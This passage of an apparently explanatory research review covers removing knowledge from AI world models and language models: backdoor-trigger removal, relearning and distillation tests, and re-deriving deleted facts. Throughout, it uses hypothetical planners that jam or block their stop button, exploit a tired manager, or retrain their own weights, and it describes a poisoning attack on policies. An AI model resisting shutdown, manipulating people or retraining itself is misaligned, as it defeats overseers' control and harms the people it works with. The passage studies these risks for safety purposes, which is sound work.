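Three random seeds for each combination gave 36 models to edit. He and Zhang compared ADE with seven other methods and with clean models trained only on the ordinary steps. They tested single predictions, 50-step rollouts and planning. In the planning test, each model ranked 32 possible five-step action sequences, and the score measured how well its ranking agreed with the correct one.

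ADE removed the triggers almost completely. Before the edit, the velocity trigger reversed the predicted motion in 91% to 100% of tests. Afterwards, it never did so for HalfCheetah or Hopper, and for Walker2d the rate was 8.3%, about the same as the clean model's 7.8%. The reward trigger had raised the predicted reward by 95 to 97 points, and after the edit the remaining error was at most 0.25.

The reward trigger results show most clearly that, at least in small models, editing the weights can correct how a planner ranks its options without further training. In HalfCheetah, the correlation between the predicted and correct rankings was 0.16 with the trigger in place, 0.66 after ADE and 0.69 for the clean model. For the other two robots, the correlation also returned to about the level of a clean model.

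The other methods worked less well than ADE. Training for five more passes through the ordinary data also removed HalfCheetah's velocity trigger, but it lowered the planning correlation from 0.45 to 0.37, whereas ADE raised it to 0.61. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the unwanted data, left the velocity trigger active in at least 92% of tests. It could use only tiny training steps because larger ones made the rollouts diverge. NPO, a method used on language models, removed Hopper's velocity trigger but raised the average error from 0.40 to 3.19 in 50-step rollouts that began in triggered situations, while ADE reduced that error to 0.21.

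This comparison may be a little unfair to the other methods, because He and Zhang tuned each of them for single-step accuracy, and different settings might have produced better plans. ADE, however, used the same settings everywhere. ADE took about one second to remove a trigger on a laptop graphics processor, compared with 18 seconds for the five extra passes.

He and Zhang also trained actors inside the edited models and tested them in the simulator. The actors started as imitators of the recorded behaviour, and training penalised them for straying far from it, so their scores are weak evidence about the world model. In one poor result, after ADE removed Hopper's reward trigger, the actors scored 24.8 on average in ordinary conditions, compared with 32.6 before the edit and 35.4 with a clean model. The three runs varied so much that the drop could be chance.

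### Outdated physics is harder to remove

To measure how far a model has forgotten the altered physics, He and Zhang compare its prediction errors in the altered world with those in the normal one:

(E_altered − E_normal) / (E_altered + E_normal)

A score of 0 means that the model predicts both worlds equally well, and a score of 0.5 means that its errors are three times as large in the altered world. The model should end up about as bad at predicting a heavy robot as a model that was never trained on one.

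| Robot and altered physics | Before the edit | After ADE | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, heavy body | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Walker2d, heavy body | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Hopper, heavy body | −0.06 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Walker2d, low friction | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Hopper, low friction | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Hopper, heavy body, third version of Dreamer | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

Of these, only HalfCheetah's model lost almost all knowledge of the altered physics. A clean model of Hopper makes errors roughly four times as large with the heavy body as with the normal one. The edited model's errors are only about twice as large with the heavy body, so it probably still contains some knowledge of heavy bodies. The last row comes from a single run on the third version of Dreamer, whose memory has a different structure. ADE removed both triggers from that version, but the error in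 its 50-step rollouts from heavy-body situations did not change.

He and Zhang also tested ADE on Hopper with one part switched off at a time. Without the change to the recurrent weights, the heavy-body score was 0.01 instead of 0.33, but both triggers still disappeared. This suggests that the model recognises a heavy body mostly from its memory of recent steps, while a trigger enters through the current input.

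Weakening the memory can worsen single-step predictions. After ADE removed the heavy body, single-step predictions for Hopper and Walker2d moved further from those of a clean model, but the error in longer rollouts fell by about half for both robots. Hopper's single-step predictions did not get worse when the recurrent weights were left unchanged.

The null-space method, which resembles AlphaEdit, barely distinguished between the two kinds of physics. For Walker2d's heavy body and HalfCheetah's low friction, the best-scoring settings left the model unchanged.

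### From triggers to stop buttons

The triggers were easy to target because they lay six standard deviations from ordinary sensor readings and He and Zhang had an exact list of the steps to remove. The models also had only about 760,000 parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as the language model in the main GRAM experiment.

Some dangerous knowledge might resemble a trigger. In the warehouse robot's data, for example, a press of the stop button is a rare and distinctive event. If the designers listed every press and everything that followed it, ADE would move the model's response towards its average on days without a press. The model would then predict that the robot keeps working, which is close to what Holtman builds by hand. This edit would make the model less accurate, whereas ADE made the faulty models more accurate. The calculation is the same, because in both cases ADE moves the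 model towards what the retained data imply. But He and Zhang did not try anything like this.

A manager's tiredness is more like the heavy body, because it is present throughout ordinary working days and a model might infer it from a pattern of recent events instead of from one unusual input. Knowledge of people would then be the kind on which ADE's results are patchy. The designers would also struggle to list the steps to remove, since almost any exchange with the manager might reveal something about tiredness.

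He and Zhang report no relearning test. The edited models stayed frozen while the actors practised in them, so the experiments don't show how quickly further training would bring back the heavy body or a trigger.

### Deleting experience instead of editing weights

Earlier work on unlearning in reinforcement learning altered policies. Much of the interest came from privacy, since people may ask a company to erase their data. *Reinforcement Unlearning* (2024) makes an agent forget a whole environment. *TrajDeleter* (2024) makes a policy learned from a fixed dataset forget particular trajectories.

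Such deletion can backfire. *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack on policies in which the attacker contributes two batches of trajectories containing the same trigger. One batch teaches the policy to act badly when the trigger appears, and the other teaches it to act well. The two partly cancel out, so a test before deployment may find little wrong. The attacker then asks the company to delete the good batch, and the bad behaviour can emerge.

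Designers who edit a world model could do something similar by accident. Suppose the warehouse robot's records show that jamming the stop button works 40% of the time. Jamming is worth 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 7 = 7.8 points, less than the 8 points for moving boxes all day, so the planner doesn't jam the button. If the designers delete only the failed attempts, perhaps because the staff filed reports about those, the model predicts that jamming always works. Jamming is now worth 9 points, so the planner chooses it.

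If a world model is still learning, designers can also discard the unwanted experience and continue training. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026), the agent does this when the physics changes. It monitors its prediction error, and when the error jumps, it discards old experience and fits the model to the new conditions. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that old data can become useful again if the earlier conditions return. *What Should World Models Forget?* (October 2026), by Anand, Duraiswami and Manocha, addresses the choice of what to keep. He and Zhang cite it as background to their tests with altered friction and mass.

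How much the model forgets depends on what it is still trained on. *Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained world models on a series of tasks in a grid world. Without countermeasures, the models forgot almost everything from the earlier tasks and predicted well only in the area that the current task covered. Removing data and continuing to train can therefore erase knowledge, but it may also erase a lot of harmless knowledge. To prevent that, designers can keep training the model on the experience they want it to retain.

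Rehearsal can also preserve knowledge that the agent no longer shows. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) studied Dreamer agents that kept replaying old experience while learning new tasks. The actor lost its skill at an earlier task, but the gap between the rewards the world model predicted for success and for failure at that task stayed at 99% to 106% of its original size. The model also still identified failure in the weakened actor's episodes. Designers who judged such an agent by its behaviour alone would wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

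Language-model agents can also hold on to an outdated rule. In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026), some agents revised one world model across four successive worlds, while others built a new one in each. The revised models were more accurate on average, by 3.5 to 9.7 points out of 100 depending on the language model. In the fourth world, though, the agents that started again did better with all three language models, by 2.8 to 10.2 points. The revised models kept predicting the effect of a rule that no longer existed. An agent that starts again can't carry over an old rule, and data filtering has the same advantage over deletion.

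### Looking for traces of deleted recordings

He and Zhang trained a clean model for comparison, but research on memorisation could offer a check that takes less computation. In *Imagined Memorisation*, Ng tested whether an outsider can work out which recordings a world model learned from. The models came from IRIS and the third version of Dreamer, two agents that practise inside their world models, and had learned from four Atari games.

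In the most successful test, the model receives the start of a recording and the actions that followed, and predicts the next few dozen frames. If these closely match the real frames, the recording was probably in the training data. Ng reports the AUC, the probability that a recording from the training data scores higher than a new one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.999 for IRIS on Ms. Pac-Man but only 0.682 for Dreamer on Krull.

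Designers could run this test on the recordings they had tried to remove. If the edited model still reproduced them better than comparable new recordings, some trace of them would remain. The choice of test would matter a great deal. On the same Ms. Pac-Man model, the standard test for language models, which relies on prediction error, identified none of the training recordings. It did worse than guessing in five of eight evaluations. According to Ng, the policies that produced the training recordings and the new ones visited different situations, which distorted the error scores. Designers would therefore want comparison recordings from the same policy that produced the recordings they had tried to remove.

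Ng also concludes that these models store memorised material mainly in the decoder, the part that produces the frames. ADE edits only the decoder's first layer, and He and Zhang tested it on short lists of body measurements instead of images. In a model that works with images, ADE might clear the memory but leave memorised images in the decoder, though these might not help a planner that uses only the predicted state and reward. It would be more serious for safety if the opposite happened, since a model could lose every trace of any particular day in the warehouse and still predict, from what it learned over many days, that jamming the button works.

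## Whether removed knowledge can be restored by retraining

An edited model can stop making a prediction but still store the information needed to make it. Researchers check for this with relearning tests, which they have run on language models and some image models, but apparently not yet on an edited world model.

### Telling recovery from fresh learning

Retraining a model on a removed fact teaches it that fact. If a model has been edited to forget that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, and someone then trains it on a sentence containing the date, it will give the right answer whether or not the edit had deleted anything.

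Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, get round this by retraining on some of the removed facts and testing others:

1. They collect facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. They make the model unlearn all of them.
3. They retrain it on four fifths of the facts.
4. They test it on the remaining fifth.

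Knowing the year Juan Carlos became king of Spain does not help anyone work out when Pac-Man was released. If training a model on the year of his accession brings back the Pac-Man date, that date must still have been in the weights.

Their definition of complete removal is

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer to a question, θ is the model's weights after its original training, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. When it is zero, even a perfect analysis of the weights would not show whether the answer was 1948 or 1949. The definition only makes sense for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

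Deeb and Roger mainly tested three unlearning methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. One was the scrambling method, RMU, and another was gradient difference, which trains the model to do worse on the unwanted facts and well on other text. The third trains the model on wrong answers. They kept the unlearning mild enough that accuracy on other questions fell by at most 5%. The unlearning used ordinary sentences, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions. Each retraining run made up to six passes over 628 facts, and the test covered 157 other facts.

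Three of the four sets contained things the model had learned in its original training: historical dates, general knowledge and hazardous knowledge from the WMDP test. On these, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. Retraining still brought back much of the model's knowledge of dates even after stronger unlearning with RMU had pushed accuracy on other questions down to 25%. Retraining also overcame RepNoise, a method that other researchers had built to resist it.

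The 88% overstates the recovery a little because it does not subtract the score expected from guessing. If the original model scores 70% on questions with four choices, a model that guesses at random scores about 25%, which counts as a recovery of 36%. A recovery of 88% means a score of 61.6%, which is 81% of the original model's advantage over guessing.

The fourth set is a control made up of random birthdays for invented people, so no model could have learned them before the experiment. A model with no earlier training on any of them scored at most 31.2% on the test birthdays after training on the others. Training on some birthdays therefore helps a model very little with the rest.

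Deeb and Roger also taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then tried to remove them. RMU again left most of the information recoverable, but with the other two methods recovery was below 35%, roughly what a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would get. These two methods may have actually deleted the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If world models behave the same way, designers might be able to delete what an agent recently learned about a new stop button, but not what it learned about people throughout training.

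A low score after retraining does not prove that the information is gone. Deeb and Roger tested a hard case by teaching the birthdays only to the first half of a network's layers and then unlearning them only in the second half, so the information must still have been in the first half. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. But if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, recovering some facts might not recover the others. The test also does not work well for skills such as programming, because it is hard to divide a skill into parts that reveal nothing about each other.

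### Why the knowledge comes back so easily

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why retraining can restore removed knowledge. In Llama 3.1, a few directions account for most of the variation in activations across the texts to be forgotten, and these directions represent what the texts have in common. Unlearning mostly moves the activations along these directions. Training on any similar text moves them back, and it often reversed more than 90% of the change.

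Their approximate formula for the share of the change that retraining reverses is

1 − exp(−cσ²n)

where σ² is the variance along a direction, n is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Suppose cσ² is 0.05 for a dominant direction. Fifty steps then reverse 92% of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same fifty steps reverse only 2.5%.

Xiao and colleagues therefore developed MCU, which leaves the dominant directions out of the unlearning objective so that the changes go into the minor ones. They combined it with two existing methods. MLP Breaking makes the feed-forward layers' outputs unlike the original ones, and CIR removes common directions from the weight updates. They used Deeb and Roger's design, retraining on four fifths of the facts. The original model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions.

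| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | Share of lost accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 94% |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 45% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |

After the full combination was applied, retraining restored only 9% of the lost accuracy on biology questions and 12% on historical dates. General knowledge was almost intact, at 64.7% on MMLU compared with 65.1% originally. But MCU needs the other methods to work well. Adding it to RMU alone lowered the cybersecurity score after retraining only from 54.6% to 53.9%.

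This is strong evidence that editing after training can do more than hide facts. But the retraining covered only a few hundred facts, and the formula implies that more steps would undo more of the edit. Xiao and colleagues think retraining can undo only part of it, because the minor directions hold details specific to each text, which other texts on the subject cannot supply. A much longer attack, like EleutherAI's with 305 million tokens, would test that.

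*Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026) also claims resistance to retraining. Its method edits each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting each entry separately. After retraining on a random tenth of the removed data, its models reproduced less of that data than models edited entry by entry. One version stayed close throughout retraining to a model that had never seen the data.

Results look worse when researchers retrain on everything they removed. Models unlearned with the method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) relearned the data more slowly than those unlearned with several older methods, but faster than a model trained from scratch without it. *BLADE* (2026) reports that a single pass through the removed data weakened the unlearning from both its own method and a rival. Retraining on all the data also teaches it afresh, so these tests exaggerate how much had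 stayed in the weights. But both papers used TOFU, a set of made-up facts that models learn by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's experiment with birthdays suggests that such facts are unusually easy to delete.

A model can also fail to relearn removed knowledge because it has lost its general abilities. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* compared 11 edited versions of Llama 3.1. A version treated with an adaptive form of RMU regained 30 percentage points after modest retraining. Some others regained little, but their general abilities had already collapsed.

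### Copying an edited model into a fresh network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model can retain knowledge even when its behaviour shows no sign of it. They trained a 100-million-parameter language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a clean model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the clean model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

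The researchers then retrained the bilingual and clean models on Korean for 500 steps, about 8 million tokens. The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the clean model learned it. But a network that started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs was about as slow as the clean model. The researchers found the same pattern after about 2 million tokens of retraining in a 300-million-parameter model meant to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

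Developers usually have no clean model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning first, then trained a fresh network on the unlearned model's outputs (*distillation*). The fresh network relearned the removed knowledge far more slowly than the model it had copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result depends on how well the initial unlearning works. In the arithmetic test, which aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, RMU left accuracy at 6.8% on the skills to be removed and cut it to 62% on those to be kept. The best alternative left 1.3% and 80% respectively, and distillation worked better with it.

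Training a fresh network is expensive, so they also tried a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the unlearned network and repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise and α sets the amount of damage. More damage makes the knowledge harder to relearn but takes more computing power to repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of data filtering with 60% to 80% of the computing power, and only 0.01% of the training data needed labels.

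UNDO's advantage was smaller on a real pretrained model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. It made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn but lowered MMLU scores by about 5%, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and MMLU performance. Lee and colleagues think they repaired the network with too little data, equal to 0.015% of what Gemma originally trained on. Their longest attack on the small language model was also modest compared with EleutherAI's attack on its own filtered models, which used about 38 times as many tokens, though those models were much larger.

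Distillation would suit an edited world model quite well. Designers could edit the model, generate predictions from it and train a fresh network on those predictions. The planner needs a separate copy anyway, and a network as small as the Dreamer models that He and Zhang edited takes little computing power to train. The fresh network would not inherit anything that lay unused in the old weights, but it would learn whatever the edited predictions still reveal, which might include a manager's tendency to approve more requests in the evening.

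### Knowledge that returns without retraining

Some traces of removed knowledge can be found without changing the weights. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) compared image classifiers that had unlearned certain pictures with classifiers retrained without them, testing both on copies of those pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice. For more than 7% of the removed pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the unlearned classifier recognised altered copies that the retrained one got wrong. They also prove that some disagreement of this kind is unavoidable unless the unlearning is exact, though the proof assumes that the two classifiers disagree on at least half of all possible inputs.

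Fine-tuning against such altered pictures reduced the problem. Nobody has shown that the problem occurs in world models, but a planner would be well suited to finding it because it tries many similar actions and keeps whichever scores best. Suppose the designers remove the prediction that jamming the stop button works, but the prediction survives for 1% of the ways to jam the button. A planner that tries 200 independently chosen ways has an 87% chance of trying at least one for which the prediction survives.

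Unlearning can also fail in a model's written reasoning. *LEMUR* (Zhong, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering questions about images. An unlearned model could leave a private fact out of its answer but still state it in the reasoning. This happened much more in models trained to reason by reinforcement learning than in the models they came from. Zhong and colleagues noticed that such a model is first uncertain among several possible values, then produces the remembered one with near certainty. Their method detects this pattern and steers the text away from the fact as the model writes, without changing the weights. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning in AI agents, warns that methods of this kind may suppress outputs while leaving the underlying representation intact.

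For an agent that plans in words, the reasoning matters more than the answer. If a web agent's reasoning includes the fact that a certain manager is careless when tired, that fact can affect which message the agent sends and when, even if the agent never mentions it to anyone.

Researchers can also look for traces of the removed knowledge inside the network. In *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, removing a direction from the activations raised some unlearned models' scores on the forgotten subject, although two of the methods showed no confirmed recovery. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues translate parts of the weights into words to see which concepts they encode. They argue that behavioural tests miss traces left in the weights, which an attacker could use to recover the erased information.

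### Frozen agents and agents that keep learning

Most of this evidence suggests that common editing methods suppress knowledge but leave it in the weights. These methods could still be useful, and Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require information to be hard enough to reach. They aim for complete removal because that threshold is difficult to measure.

Suppressing knowledge can be enough if the planning model is frozen, because the knowledge can affect plans only through the model's predictions. If the edited warehouse model always predicts that jamming the button achieves nothing, the robot has no reason to jam it, even if a few hundred training steps would restore the old prediction.

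This holds only if the agent cannot retrain the model. A software agent that can run programs and reach its own weights might start a training run, or find the original model and use that instead. Someone who steals the weights can also retrain them. The edit must also hold for the unusual inputs that a search turns up, and a relearning test does not measure whether it does.

Whether an agent that keeps learning recovers removed knowledge depends largely on what it learns from. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a small model to remove a secret, then retrained it. Training on the secret itself restored it within one to three steps, but during fifty steps on background text from the same domain, the probability of the secret stayed below 0.3%. A probe could still read the secret from the edited model every time, so the edit had not erased it.

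The warehouse robot is like the model that trains on its secret, because it observes the stop button every day. Even completely removing its knowledge of the button would only delay relearning.

Removal matters more when the agent's new experience has nothing to do with the dangerous subject. An AI agent that learns from travel bookings will never come across virology, so knowledge that was removed should stay gone unless the agent can work it out some other way. If the edit only suppressed the knowledge, ordinary training might restore it by accident. Training on background text did not restore it in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, but training on Wikipedia text did in EleutherAI's tests, so filtering and GRAM are safer choices for this kind of agent.

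Knowledge of people falls between these cases. An office agent may never again see the exchanges that its designers removed, but it sees similar ones every day. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats retraining on the same kind of data and retraining on related data as separate attacks. The agent's designers would have to test both.

Designers can avoid much of this problem by training only the original model on new data and giving the planner a freshly edited copy each time. Resistance to relearning then matters mainly if someone steals the edited copy or if the agent can start its own training runs. But every new edit has to succeed, and the designers have to guard the original, which still contains the dangerous knowledge.

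Deeb and Roger's test would need changes to work on a world model, because facts about how the world works are rarely independent. If a robot relearns that eight buttons stop it, it will probably predict that a ninth does too, even if the edit had removed all knowledge of the ninth. Comparing the edited model with a clean one, as Lee and colleagues do, avoids this problem. Both kinds of model already exist in work by He and Zhang, who could retrain each on data from a heavy robot and count the steps until it predicts that robot accurately. If the clean model took 2,000 steps and the edited one took 100, the edit would have left most of the knowledge in place.

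## Whether removed knowledge can be derived again

Even if an edit removes every trace of a dangerous fact from the weights, the agent may still recover the fact by inferring it from its remaining knowledge or by observing the world again.

### How a planner rebuilds a deleted fact

Suppose designers delete a model's knowledge that action A leads to outcome C, but the model still predicts that A leads to situation B with probability 0.9 and that B leads to C with probability 0.8. A two-step rollout then reaches C with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The planner can recover the deleted link without any special reasoning ability, because every rollout feeds one prediction into the next.

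A world model of a warehouse might learn that parking a forklift in front of the stop button keeps staff from reaching it, and that work continues uninterrupted all day when staff can't reach the button. If the model predicts one step at a time, it may never have stored a direct link between parking the forklift there and a full day of uninterrupted work, so an editor can only delete the separate links.

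The editor only has to weaken routes that would score higher than the best harmless plan. If C is worth 10 points and that plan is worth 4, these are the routes that reach C with probability above 0.4. With three routes at 0.72, 0.5 and 0.3, the editor has to weaken the first two. But if someone later doubles the reward for C, the third route scores 6 and beats the harmless plan.

Editing is easiest when every route to a dangerous outcome depends on the same step. A forklift, a stack of boxes and a locked door all work by preventing a button press from stopping the robot, so Holtman's edit to the effect of the press makes all three useless. Knowledge of people has no obvious shared step, because a planner can influence a manager in many unrelated ways.

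### Deducing removed facts from retained ones

Experiments on language models show how many links an editor may have to remove. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call a fact k *deeply unlearned* if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where K is the set of facts the model knew, U is the set it has lost, R is a set of logical rules, and Ω is everything that follows from the remaining facts by those rules.

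Researchers fine-tuned four models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details of invented people. One fact was that Camila Flores has a child, Wyatt Ross. Deleting it achieves little if the model retains the facts that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, because the deleted fact can be derived from them. Removing one relationship so that it can't be derived again can require deleting more than ten facts, although the editor can often choose which ones.

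Wu and colleagues tried to remove 55 relationships, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. The simplest, gradient ascent, could remove the target fact alone with little other damage. But no method removed at least 80% of the facts needed for deep unlearning while keeping 80% of the rest. The best one kept 77%, a large loss for removing a single fact.

Outside family trees, related facts often make a conclusion likely without proving it. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested 200 real-world facts in each of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. After unlearning, they collected the related facts each model still held and asked a stronger language model how well these supported the removed fact. Counting facts that could still be inferred this way lowered the measured effectiveness of unlearning by at least 20% in most cases.

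In one example, unlearning left a model uncertain whether B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model still linked the firm with Brookfield Office Properties, which it still identified as the owner of Brookfield Place. The judge used these two links to infer that the firm had created Brookfield Place. Facts that the model held with low confidence also helped the judge, so an editor can't safely ignore weak associations.

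Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to remove both a target fact and the facts a model could use to derive it. Their method searches the model for chains of facts that support the target, using its answers and names decoded from its internal activity. It then finds the *minimum cut*, the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain it found. A fact has more weight if the model is more confident of it.

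They tested the method on 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels in each of two models, Qwen3.5 (27 billion parameters) and Gemma 4 (31 billion). The table gives results for one of their five unlearning methods, a version of NPO that also trains the model on facts to keep. "Chains broken" ranges from 0 (no effect) to 1. "Nearby facts" is the share of neighbouring questions that the model answers as it did before.

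| Facts removed | Qwen3.5: chains broken | Qwen3.5: nearby facts | Gemma 4: chains broken | Gemma 4: nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

The minimum cut worked well in Qwen3.5 but left many chains usable in Gemma 4. One reason may be that the search missed more chains in Gemma 4. It found 1,376 valid ones, while a search guided by a map of the novels' facts found 2,794. The method also became less effective as the list of targets grew. In Qwen3.5, the average score across the five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200.

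These three studies measure what a reasoner could deduce from a model's remaining facts, though the model itself may deduce less. This standard is reasonable for a planner if the facts are predictions about actions, because the planner's search chains those predictions together.

Testing removal by asking for the fact directly could be misleading. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, found that language models recalled well-connected facts more often than isolated ones before unlearning, but less often afterwards. A well-connected fact may therefore seem unusually well removed, even though its connections offer the most ways to derive it again.

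### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

A model can also infer a fact from hints that each reveal almost nothing. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Connecting the Dots* because developers might censor a dangerous fact but leave traces of it elsewhere, for example in standard laboratory protocols.

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances from known cities to places identified only by labels such as "City 50337". Each distance confines the place to a circle on the globe, and three such circles usually meet at only one point. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added noise to the distances. The training data included about 5,000 of these statements for each place. The model could then identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about the local food, without being given the distances again or writing out any reasoning.

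In other tests, models worked out the bias of a coin from the results of individual tosses, and the formula behind pairs of numbers. They were unreliable and could not work out some of the formulas. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them, and both models are now far behind the best ones.

Later work found related abilities. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), language models can use facts from earlier training to explain data they see afterward. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations For Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which models trained only to make risky choices could sometimes report that they were risky.

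A model that keeps learning could reconstruct a deleted fact from records that never state it. A frozen planning model can't, because this kind of inference happens during training. The hints might come from the agent's own past behaviour. If an old policy always sent its requests in the evening, a new model trained on its records might infer that managers are more compliant then. Richens and colleagues have shown that a capable policy's choices can reveal a lot about the world.

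### What better reasoning can supply

In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. Their training data did not contain the proofs, so the systems had to derive them by reasoning. Theorems are therefore poor candidates for deletion, because they follow from axioms and methods that a useful model has to keep. The same is true of many algorithms, and perhaps of some software attacks if the agent can read the code.

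Byrnes argues that an AI able to work out how an engine runs could also work out human psychology. This is less certain, because psychology has no short list of axioms. But a model that includes the facts that people get tired and that tired people check less carefully has most of the information needed to predict when a manager will approve a doubtful request.

Reasoning cannot recover a fact that is unrelated to everything the model still knows. The random birthdays Deeb and Roger invented are an extreme example, since even a perfect reasoner could only guess them. Many facts in experimental science are easier to derive than a random birthday but harder than a theorem, because theory limits the possible values but a measurement is needed to find the right one.

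Suppose a laboratory procedure has five settings, each with 20 plausible values, and works only if all five are right. There are 20⁵ = 3.2 million combinations. If reasoning narrows each setting to four values, 4⁵ = 1,024 remain, and the planner still needs a laboratory to find the right one. An agent that can run experiments, or persuade people to run them, might find it, but one that can only write text could not.

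A planner might derive a correct procedure but lack the necessary materials, or the manual skill that technicians acquire by practice and rarely write down. These obstacles may prevent harm, but they would do so even if nobody had edited the world model, so they are not evidence that the deletion worked.

*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a direct test of whether a model can derive removed knowledge again. Researchers would remove a scientific result and the knowledge that directly supports it, then ask the model to derive the result from its remaining axioms and tools. The removal must be thorough, because a model that kept a hidden copy of the result would also appear to succeed.

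### When experience contradicts the edit

An agent that continues to act collects evidence about its edited predictions, and how much it collects depends on what the designers falsified. If the model predicts that pressing the stop button has no effect, every real press can contradict it. An edit that makes an action look useless is partly protected from such evidence. For example, if the model predicts that jamming the button achieves nothing, the planner has no reason to jam it, so the robot may never see that prediction fail.

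Exploration weakens this protection. Some agents receive a *curiosity reward* for visiting situations that their world model predicts badly. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) describes two versions that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991:

- reward = prediction error
- reward = prediction error before a training step − prediction error after it

Suppose the edited model predicts that jamming the button has no chance of working, but the robot tries it and it works. The squared error is 1. If one training step raises the predicted probability to 0.3, the error falls to 0.49. The robot earns a reward of 1 under the first rule and 0.51 under the second, so both rules encourage it to jam the button again.

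Restoring the edit after every update can make this worse. The error returns to 1 each time, so under the first rule the button becomes a permanent source of reward. The second rule has the same problem if the agent measures its improvement before the designers restore the edit. They could avoid this by calculating the curiosity reward from the original model, which already predicts the jam correctly, so the agent would get almost no reward for causing it.

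### How quickly a deleted transition might return

No published experiment appears to have deleted a transition from an agent's world model and timed its return during further learning.

The closest measurement is of how a model learned rules it had never seen. In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) used ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games whose rules players have to discover. They trained a model with 35 million parameters on recordings of some games, then showed it a person playing a new one. The model predicted each frame before receiving it, then updated its weights.

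The researchers tracked 69 rules, such as one that makes a tile rotate any piece placed on it. They counted a rule as learned once the model's accuracy on the squares the rule changes stayed at 80% or more. The model learned about four fifths of the rules within a single play, and half of all the rules within about 80 occurrences. Without updates, it predicted only one in seven rules well enough to meet that standard. If an edit deleted a rule, the model might relearn it at a similar speed, and probably sooner if the edit had only suppressed it.

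With broad earlier training, the model averaged 69% accuracy, compared with 35% for a network that started from random weights. After seeing a rule for key presses work 10 to 19 times, the model also predicted its effects with about 80% accuracy in places where it had not seen that key used. Hiding only some examples of a rule might therefore do little to stop a model from learning it.

Hiding every example worked much better. For 32 of the rules, Onoda and colleagues withheld every transition in which the rule operated from training. Accuracy on those rules stayed close to that of a model with no updates, 43 percentage points below normal, while accuracy on the other rules fell by only 3.4 points. This is direct evidence that a world model can keep learning without filling a particular gap. But the model was small, the games had fixed rules, and the researchers had an exact log of when each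 rule operated, which a warehouse does not have.

Robots may need much more experience. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), an agent based on a world model took about 10,000 steps to adapt to one change in how a physical model car behaved. Adapting from a simulated car to the physical one took about 40,000 steps. These figures measure how long the whole agent took to adapt, so they can't be compared directly with the counts from the video games.

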